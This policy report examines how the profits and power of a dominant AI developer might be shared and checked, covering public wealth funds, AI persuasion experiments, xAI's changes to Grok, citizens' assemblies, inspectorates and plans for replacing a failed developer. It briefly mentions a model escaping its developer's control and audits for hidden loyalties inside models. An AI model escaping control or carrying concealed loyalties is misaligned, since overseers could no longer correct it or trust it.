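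Alaska's dividend is a small basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. To study whether it led people to stop working, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had resembled its own before the dividends began. The share of Alaskans with jobs did not fall, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less, while the money residents spent in local shops created new jobs. In a later study, Andrew Bibler, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found that after larger payments, women, particularly mothers of young children, worked somewhat fewer hours, while more men found work.

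A payment of $1,000 or $2,000 a year is too small to live on, so these studies reveal little about a full basic income. If machines did most of the work, though, it would matter much less whether a basic income discouraged people from working. Giving every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or 65% of the profits of the company in the windfall example.

Norway created its oil fund by law in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and also owns part of many oilfields. The fund invests only abroad. It is worth about $2 trillion and owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value each year, or nearly $11,000 per Norwegian, on public services and pensions rather than paying dividends to individuals.

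Norway could tax oil profits at 78% because the oil lay under its seabed and no company could take it elsewhere. An AI developer could copy its model to another country in hours, though it would still need data centres there to run it. Norway also set its terms while companies still needed its permission to drill. A government that licensed frontier training could require developers to give it shares in return for a licence, but only while they still needed one.

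### Giving people a stake

Several 2026 proposals would give the public a share in AI companies. In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and give every citizen a stake. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged that the gains might otherwise concentrate "within a small number of firms like OpenAI". In August, OpenAI awarded grants to 14 independent projects that follow up its policy ideas (OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026)), but the grants do not commit it to handing over any shares. OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains*, a weak source, reports that the idea reached the Trump administration in June and that Bernie Sanders proposed a much more aggressive 50% tax on stock.

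In his June essay, Amodei proposed giving workers more help as AI did more damage to employment. Governments would first replace part of the lost pay of people who had to take lower-paid jobs, and give employers tax breaks for keeping staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he would consider a basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also suggested universal capital accounts, through which each person would own investments. Anthropic promised substantial funding for its work on job displacement, but Amodei did not say what tax rate the company would accept.

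The United States has started something like these accounts. Under a 2025 law, the federal government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families could begin adding money in July 2026. The money goes into funds that hold mostly American shares. At 7% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by age 18. Older Americans get no deposit, and richer families can add far more than poor ones.

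Shares have an advantage over fixed payments when nobody knows how rich AI will make its owners. If AI earns less than expected, the public loses little, and if one company wins everything, the public's shares in it rise in value. But a fund would have to own shares in the company that wins. A fund that bought only listed shares could have bought Anthropic's in November 2026 but not OpenAI's, which were not yet on sale to the public.

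Public ownership could also make a winner harder to restrain. If every voter's savings depended on a monopoly's profits, breaking it up would make voters poorer, at least at first. A state that owned a large stake would have the same conflict of interest. A fund that spread its money over the whole economy, as OpenAI proposes, would reduce the problem but give the public a smaller share of the winner.

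### Countries where the winner is not based

Most of these plans would share the money within only one country. If the $1 trillion from the windfall example went only to Americans, they would get about $3,000 each instead of $123. American voters might well prefer that. But people elsewhere also have a claim to the money, because developers train their models on writing and art from all over the world. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists compensation for this work as one reason to distribute AI's profits widely.

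Poor countries could lose their chance to catch up with rich ones, as well as a share of the profits. For about 75 years they have grown faster, on average, than the richest countries, largely by combining imported machines and methods with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop if robots make cheap labour unnecessary. Each country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital it already had. Raw materials would help only a few countries, since natural resources earn about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of the deposits in poorer countries.

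A country where the winning company isn't based can still tax the use of its services. Kenya could tax AI subscriptions and spend the money on Kenyans, but Kenyans might also pay most of the tax, unless the company cut its price to keep customers. A tax on the company's local revenue has much the same limitation, and it can provoke the company's home government. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A country that also depended on the winner's AI to run its hospitals would find it even harder to resist such pressure.

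Governments can instead buy shares in the leading developers before one of them wins. If Norway's fund owned 1.5% of the company in the windfall example, its part of the yearly profits would be about $95 billion, or $17,000 per Norwegian. But countries with no savings to invest, which would need the money most, would get nothing this way. They would have to rely on a windfall clause, foreign aid or a profit-sharing treaty like the one Forethought drafted.

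### Sharing or charity?

A payment that the winner can stop at any time is charity. By that standard, most of what AI companies have offered so far is charity. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The sum could be enormous, but the founders will choose who gets it, and the recipients have no right to demand it. The same is true of grants from the OpenAI Foundation, although charity law limits how it can use its money.

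| Payment | Who could stop it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges and company grants | The donors | Mainly their reputation |
| Windfall clause | The company, by breaking or evading it | A court, if someone has the right to sue |
| Basic income paid from taxes | The legislature, or a winner that refuses to pay tax | Voters and tax officials |
| Dividend from a public fund | The legislature or government | Voters, and sometimes a constitution |
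| Shares that people own themselves | The company can withhold dividends; the state can seize the shares | Courts, and the owners' freedom to sell |

Alaska shows that a legal right to a payment may not guarantee it. A formula in state law had long set the dividend, but in 2016, when oil revenue was low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. The constitution protects the fund's capital, but the dividend depends on a new political decision every year. Residents can at least vote out a governor who cuts it, a power the public doesn't have over the head of a company.

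Mowshowitz writes that if people can no longer earn a living or threaten anyone's power, even government redistribution "is charity", because those in control could end it. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful and expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, because the economy would no longer need high rewards to make people work hard. They also think ordinary people could keep some power after their labour loses its value, since many people may still be able to disrupt society. Mowshowitz doubts this, because AI would also surpass people at using force.

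Legal rights still matter even if he is right about where power would lie. A winner could end a voluntary donation by stopping payments, but to cancel shares that millions of people owned in their own names, it would have to defy courts in many countries or persuade governments to change the law, and everyone would see it happen. Shareholders could also have sold some of their shares beforehand and bought land or other companies, so they would still own something if the winner later refused to pay.

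## What one dominant AI system would do to public debate and culture

Shares and other legal rights protect people from a winner only if enough of them can tell when it has broken the rules, and care. That is most of what cultural capacity means in practice, and it raises three questions:

- Can people form judgements of the winner that its own system does not shape?
- Would one system narrow the range of ideas and values?
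- Would people accept its authority?

### Can people judge the winner for themselves?

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and others that first appeared in June 2026. The updated version reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

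In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI moved people's opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The human persuaders did less well:

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
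|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

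The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When held to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

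In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation therefore gives a winner little lasting influence, but people might talk to a dominant system every day, and nobody knows whether the effects would build up. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation with a stranger, so they were a better audience than most campaigners get.

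Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every political party could use the same AI, its supplier could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the model would argue for. The supplier also controls how persuasive the model is. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes earlier experiments in which AISI tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people. Training and instructions affected persuasiveness more than model size did, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

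### How an owner changed its chatbot's answers

In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI showed how quickly an owner can change a chatbot's politics. In February, users discovered that xAI had instructed its chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions.

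In July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI apologised. That month Grok also answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day's version answered low birth rates instead. The New York Times later asked different versions of Grok 41 political questions and found that xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right by 11 July.

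The Grok incidents show that an owner can change overnight what a system tells millions of people, on purpose or by accident, though they don't show that Grok changed anyone's vote. Outsiders noticed partly because the changes were crude and Grok posted many of its answers publicly on X. A dominant developer could make subtler changes in private conversations, and users would have no equally good system to compare the answers with.

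An independent body could put the same few hundred questions to the dominant system every day, from ordinary accounts, and publish any changes in the answers. This would be cheap and would have caught most of what happened to Grok. It would be less likely to catch a system that gave different answers to different kinds of people. Somebody would also have to decide whether a change corrected a bias or introduced one.

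### The case that AI advice would help

People are often badly informed already, and good AI advice might improve their judgement. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2026 that talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

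AI may also help people who disagree find common ground. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that read the opinions of members of small British groups and drafted statements the whole group might support. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Google DeepMind could become the dominant developer, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the experiment.

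Using an AI system can also improve how well people later do without it. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) gave 315 people maths problems, and some worked through them with an AI tutor that offered hints instead of solutions. On a test without help, people who had used the tutor got about 59% right, compared with 42% for those who had worked alone. The test came only a minute after the lesson, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the learning lasts.

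These benefits are real, and one very good system could bring them to everyone, but they depend on the operator wanting people to be well informed. Costello and colleagues later found that AI could also talk people into believing conspiracy theories. In the persuasion experiments, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI should be compared with whatever it replaces, and much political advocacy is misleading. By that standard, an honest winner might improve public debate, but voters would have trouble telling whether it was still honest.

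### Would everyone end up thinking alike?

In The Korea Times' *AI supremacy*, the venture capitalist Daniel Shin worries that algorithms will narrow society "into a self-reinforcing consensus". Researchers have tested a more modest version of this worry by studying whether AI models give similar answers and whether people who use them write more alike.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

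These scores exaggerate how similar the answers are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request have a lot in common. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72. Pairs of answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so a smaller effect remained.

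Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors for time from newer models, and about 80% of them compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since ancient Greece, so a human group might favour it too. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did compare models with people. They gave 102 people and models from seven companies creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. Individually, the models did as well as the people, but their answers were much more alike than the people's. Instructions to be more creative helped only slightly. The models are now old, but of these studies, this one gives the best evidence that AI models vary less than people do.

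If today's models already resemble one another, a single winner would remove less variety than one might expect. The writing experiment by Kumar and colleagues offers some evidence that the number of assistants still matters. People who used either Claude or ChatGPT wrote better essays than people who worked alone, but their ideas were slightly more alike, with an average similarity of 0.748 instead of 0.735. People who used both assistants at once averaged 0.737. The difference between using one assistant and using two narrowly missed statistical significance. The two assistants also had different roles, such as suggesting counterarguments and checking evidence, which might explain the result. If so, a single winner could preserve variety by offering assistants with different roles.

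The owner could also adapt its system to each user. The mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) suggests that personalized assistants can preserve differences between writers that a shared assistant would wear away. But these assistants might vary widely in style and still all follow the owner's rules about politics.

AI can change what people say as well as how they say it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use AI. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. Participants chose how much to use AI, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

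A second test avoids that problem. The researchers had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. The students' own revisions had gone in many directions, but the models moved the essays in the same direction. One student had written that the cars' perks did not outweigh their cons. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

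AI might also gradually change shared standards. One analysis found that AI had written or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference in 2026. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, these reviews focused less on whether the research was clear or important, and gave scores that averaged a full point higher. The bigger worry is that AI use could narrow people's moral or political values over the years, but nobody has shown that it does.

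Writing was becoming more uniform before chatbots arrived. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) describes software trained to guess scientists' native languages from their English papers. The software is less accurate on newer papers, and the largest drop came around 2016, when machine translation improved.

Uniformity may do less harm than people fear. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds most objections to relying on a single decision-making algorithm weak or inconclusive. It accepts that several algorithms together give more information than one, as long as the one is no better than any of the others. But a dominant developer's system might be much better, and using several worse ones instead could then give worse answers.

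That argument concerns the quality of decisions more than who controls them. If five similar models had five owners, no single person could quickly change all of them. In Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Anthony Aguirre also warns of "near total intellectual dependence" and of the end of human culture once AI makes or selects nearly everything people read, watch and hear. He offers no measurements, but in the essay experiment the people with a single assistant were the least confident about writing well on their own.

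### Would people accept its authority?

Surveys suggest that a winner would start with little trust in many countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in people's own government ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and was 44% in the United States. In a differently worded survey reported in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed.

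Countries differ even more in their attitudes to AI. In a November 2025 survey by Edelman, a public relations company, 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. According to the 2025 AI Index, 47% of people across the surveyed countries trusted AI companies to protect their personal data, down from 50% a year earlier.

People may use a system without trusting it. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, found in its international surveys that people trusted chatbots more than the companies that make them. A winner could therefore become part of everyone's daily life without persuading people that it had the right to make decisions for them.

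These surveys did not cover a single winner, and opinions could change quickly if the winner's system cured diseases or made people richer. High approval would also be hard to interpret if people had formed their opinion of the company by asking its AI, because it might reflect the company's performance or the AI's persuasiveness. Surveys carried out now, while there are still several developers, at least give a baseline.

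### Letting the public write the rules

A dominant system would be more legitimate if the public helped decide how it behaves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half the ideas in this constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The new model performed as well as one trained on the company's version and showed less bias against social groups.

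The exercise worked best where people already agreed. Participants fell into two groups with different opinions, and the constitution included only proposals that both groups supported. Some people wanted the AI to put the common good before individual rights and others wanted the reverse, so the constitution left out both rules. A dominant system would still have to answer questions on which people disagree, and someone other than the participants would decide those answers.

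Later exercises reached more countries. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond to difficult requests, then compared their views with its own rules. It adopted some of the changes this suggested and rejected others. In its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project regularly asks people in dozens of countries what they want from AI. Companies learn things from these exercises that they might not otherwise know, but they decide which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

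Citizens' assemblies could deal with more divisive questions. A public body picks people at random to represent the population. They hear from experts and debate for several weekends before making recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them.

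An assembly on AI would need a law requiring the developer or the legislature to act on its decisions, or at least to hold a vote on them. Its members would also need expert advice that did not come from the winner. An assembly of Americans could not give a global system much legitimacy in Nigeria or Indonesia.

### Advisers the winner does not control

People could use an independent AI adviser to check what the dominant system told them. In the persuasion experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far more than most people would look up. The researchers used AI to check these claims, so software can already do at least part of this work. The adviser could be less capable than the dominant system, because checking a claim is often easier than thinking of it. But it could miss a misleading choice of true facts, and if it were built on the dominant system's model,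 it might share that model's bias.

A regulator could instead limit how much a chatbot says in political conversations, or how fast. In the experiments, such limits removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. But they would also deprive people of information they had asked for, and the company could lift them for its own campaigns unless somebody was checking.

Local and public-service models would give people an alternative to the dominant system. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, and published details of its training data. Such models could reflect local languages and customs better than a global one. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research showing that AI assistance pushes non-Western writers towards Western styles. But Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models, and most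 people will probably choose the system that gives them the best answers.

Governments could increase the use of public models by putting them in schools, libraries and public offices. They would also be tempted to influence the answers, as some already do with state broadcasters. Long-term funding and a board that ministers could not dismiss would make such influence harder. If the winner were a state project, its government would have little reason to pay for a public model that contradicted it, so its citizens would have to rely on models from abroad or copies they already had.

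## Which institutions must come first, and is there time to build them?

A government can pay for a public AI model at almost any time, but it can examine a dominant developer's best model only if the developer cannot refuse. This suggests that institutions that only spend money can come later, but those that depend on bargaining power must exist before anyone wins, because a winner could refuse to cooperate with them.

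### How willingness to share fades

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the main argument for the rule. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Either might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make that bargain.

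A simple calculation suggests that the offer would shrink well before then. Suppose a leader has a probability p of winning everything, and a share x of the prize is worth √x to it, so half the prize is worth 71% as much as the whole. Competing to the end is worth p, and a settlement is worth √x. The leader accepts only if x is at least p², so the most it will give up is

1 − p²

A leader with an even chance of winning would give up as much as 75% of the prize. At 90% it would give up as much as 19%, and at 99% only 2%. If it valued power in proportion to the amount it held, it would offer even less, a share equal to its chance of losing, which is 10% when its chance of winning is 90%. Both calculations assume that everyone would keep the bargain.

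The same thing could happen inside a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost all Americans might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take over the government. But the people who might gain that power would fight the restrictions harder as it became clearer who they were.

### The strongest counterexample

American reformers restrained the industrial trusts only after the trusts had become dominant. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a Noema magazine essay by Weyl, Evans and White, uses the Progressive Era as a precedent for adapting to AI. Trusts and party machines had gathered enormous power by the late nineteenth century, and reformers responded with antitrust enforcement, independent regulators, a professional civil service and the direct election of senators. Standard Oil already dominated its market when Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890.

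America's industrial trusts still needed workers, who could strike, and politicians, whom voters could remove. Journalists such as Ida Tarbell could find people who knew what the companies had done, and no trust had an army that could defeat the government's. The institutions must therefore exist before the winner in AI stops needing the people who would enforce the rules. A company that dominated sales might not reach that point for decades, but a state with an automated army might reach it quickly.

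Building an institution early also doesn't guarantee that it will last. 80,000 Hours warns that people in power could remove safeguards that became inconvenient. OpenAI capped profits years before the cap could have mattered, but later replaced it. An early institution therefore needs its own money and staff, and changing it should require the consent of more than one body.

The spending part of the rule also needs correcting. A government can decide later how to pay people, but it first needs a legal claim to the winner's money.

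### Eight institutions

| Institution | Test it serves | Smallest working form | Status in December 2026 | Must it come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate with access to unreleased models | See | A few dozen engineers with a legal right to test models during training | Voluntary in the United States; Europe's strongest powers cover models on the market | Yes |
| Power to block release or use | Stop | An official who can get a court order within days, including against internal use | Europe can restrict models on its market; American versions are bills and drafts | Yes |
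| Independent access to top models for courts and legislatures | See; correct | Secure access to two developers' best models, with technical staff | Mostly proposals | Yes, while there are two developers |
| Whistleblower protection | See | A ban on retaliation, and a secure line to an official who can act | California protects some safety staff; a draft federal bill would go further | Yes, while developers still have human staff |
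| Divided authority over military and police AI | Stop; correct | Large autonomous forces need approval from two branches of government | Largely executive policy; Amodei proposes laws | Yes |
| Public ownership claim | Share | A right to shares if a developer's profits pass a set level | Proposals | The claim, yes; the payments, no |
| International body | See; stop | A joint inspection team from a few countries | Safety institutes cooperate; the United States and China have agreed on an incident channel | A narrow version, yes |
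| Plan for replacing a failed developer | Correct | Stored copies of its models, and a court that can appoint managers | Ordinary company, competition and bankruptcy law | The power and the copies, yes; the choice of managers, no |

Divided control of armed force may be the hardest institution to add late, because a leader who already commanded an obedient automated army could use it against anyone who proposed dividing control. The public ownership claim can start as a government right to a few percent of a developer's shares, which the government would exercise only if the developer became extraordinarily profitable.

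### The bills in Washington

The American entries in the table could change soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain. On 4 December, AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws.

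An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bipartisan bill that would make reviews by the National Security Agency compulsory. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an agency with too few inspectors could end up approving models by default.

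Anthropic's draft bill sets a high bar for blocking a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), officials would have to show that the model could soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, and that this was foreseeable. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The danger would have to involve biological weapons, cyberattacks or the model's escape from its developer's control, so a model that only gave its owner a permanent lead over everyone else would not qualify.

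Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Those audits could reveal a runaway lead, but someone else would need the power to respond to it.

Courts and legislatures should have their own technical advice by the time the government gains the power to block any AI model, because a president with that power would have leverage over every developer. 80,000 Hours points out that more government oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. Anthropic's draft puts a judge in charge, but a judge who depended on the government's experts might find it hard to question them. Congress had its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Weyl and colleagues want legislatures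 to rebuild that capacity.

Officials also need permission to use good AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observed in 2025 that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. Changing procurement and secrecy rules takes time, so a legislature that waited until a crisis to start might have the right to use a model but no approved computer to run it on.

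If state AI laws lapsed before a federal inspectorate was working, developers would face less oversight in the meantime. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and the power to block unsafe models, but that their draft would override state AI laws.

### Whistleblowers while there are still employees

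Inspectors often need an insider to tell them where to look. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat after the story came out.

California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This protection covers only people whose job includes handling such risks, so an engineer on another team has less protection. Anthropic's draft would also protect whistleblowers.

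Suppose an engineer learned that her company was secretly a year ahead of everyone else. Being ahead is legal, so a law that covered only reports of wrongdoing would not protect her if she told a regulator. A broader law could cover employees, contractors and outside evaluators who confidentially report hidden capabilities. The regulator would also need the power to check her report before the company could hide the evidence.

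Whistleblower protection will become less useful as AI replaces the staff who could report wrongdoing. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed lines. They want this done soon, because researchers will lose most of their influence once AI does their work. Records of what AI agents did, and on whose orders, could replace some of the evidence that human witnesses provide. An outside body would have to hold a copy of these records so that the developer could not alter them unnoticed.

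### How to replace a failed developer

A developer can fail by going bankrupt, losing control of its model or abusing its power. After a bankruptcy, somebody has to keep the service running. Loss of control may require a shutdown, and abuse may require new leaders.

Bank regulators already deal with similar emergencies. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on Friday 10 March 2023, American regulators took it over and reopened it the following Monday under a new chief executive. They had the legal power to do so and had done the same with hundreds of smaller banks. The largest banks must also plan for their own failure. They began submitting these plans in 2012, and regulators rejected five as not credible in 2016, so a workable plan can take years even when companies cooperate.

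Replacing an AI developer's management would require copies of its models and software held outside its control, along with the keys needed to run them. Its contracts with data centres would have to continue under the new managers. Splitting the encryption key between several bodies would make the copies harder to steal or misuse. Auditors would also have to check for hidden loyalties to the old leaders, which could leave those leaders largely in control.

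The new managers would also need engineers. OpenAI's staff helped reverse their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, and they could use the same threat against court-appointed managers. Engineers from another frontier developer might be able to step in, but only if one still existed, which is a strong reason to prepare the plan while the competition is close.

### How long institutions take to build

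The table shows how long five institutions took to begin some useful work, and when a new one would be ready if it started in January 2027 and moved at the same pace.

| Institution | Proposal | First operation | Time taken | Same pace from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953, President Eisenhower's speech | July 1957, its statute takes effect | 44 months | September 2030 |
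| Intelsat | July 1961, President Kennedy's invitation to other countries | June 1965, commercial service | 47 months | December 2030 |
| Alaska's fund | 1976, constitutional amendment | February 1977, first deposit | About a year | Early 2028 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021, Commission's proposal | August 2026, enforcement against general-purpose models | 63 months | April 2032 |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023, announcement of a taskforce | November 2023, institute opens | 6 months | July 2027 |

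How long each institution took to build depends heavily on which dates are used. Counting from the Baruch Plan of 1946 would add more than seven years to the IAEA's time, and Alaska didn't pay its first dividend until 1982. Parts of the EU AI Act applied before August 2026.

New institutions also tend to start with little power. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the full nuclear regime took decades to develop. In 1997, after Iraq had concealed a weapons programme, the IAEA's members approved stricter inspections aimed at hidden sites. Belfield proposes a similarly gradual route for AI. National institutes would first test models and share results, then agree on standards, and later try out inspections of data centres.

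The British institute opened quickly, partly because it did not need a new law, but it had no power to demand access to models. Six months after the opening, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported that the institute had not received access to frontier models before release. It has since tested some with the developers' consent.

Governments moved much faster in the 2020 pandemic. Britain announced on 20 March that it would pay most of the wages of furloughed workers, and employers could claim the money from 20 April. Parliament gave ministers sweeping emergency powers in less than a week. In the United States, Trump signed a relief law on 27 March, and the first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks later.

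These schemes relied on systems that already existed. British tax officials had been receiving employers' payroll figures every payday since 2013, and American officials had many people's bank details. People whose details they lacked waited longer. Skilled staff were harder to produce quickly. London's emergency hospital was built in nine days but treated only 54 patients in the first wave, partly because it had too few trained nurses.

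The pandemic therefore supports the idea that spending can come later, provided governments have the money and know whom to pay. It offers less encouragement for an AI inspectorate, which would need people as scarce as those nurses. A dominant developer would also have reason to resist inspection, whereas most of the companies that claimed wage support in 2020 wanted the help.

### Fast and slow forecasts

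OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sets March 2028, 15 months from now, as the target for an automated AI researcher. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave about a 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. Both companies have an interest in making rapid progress seem likely. OpenAI said in September that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours.

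Independent forecasters generally expect more time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI could automate AI research well before it qualified as AGI. The institute also thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert underestimates progress.

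If OpenAI meets its target, a government would still have time to open a testing institute, protect whistleblowers and prepare a payment scheme. An international body that took as long to set up as Intelsat would arrive almost three years late, though a few governments might avoid that delay by starting with a much narrower agreement. Both fast dates fall within Trump's term, so any new federal law would need his signature or a large bipartisan majority. If the slow forecasts are right, there is time to build all eight institutions and repair them when they fail.

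Starting early is safer because being unprepared for fast AI progress would do more harm than preparing too soon for slow progress. A small inspectorate would be useful even with today's models. But this argument is weaker for institutions that would be expensive or hard to undo, such as a single international AGI project.

### Laws that wait for a trigger

Legislators could pass a law now that takes effect only when AI reaches a set point. Many developers' safety policies already contain similar promises, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". Under these, dangerous capabilities trigger particular safeguards. A law would take the decision away from the developer. It might also be easier to pass, because a legislator who thinks automated research is decades away would expect the law to have no effect for decades.

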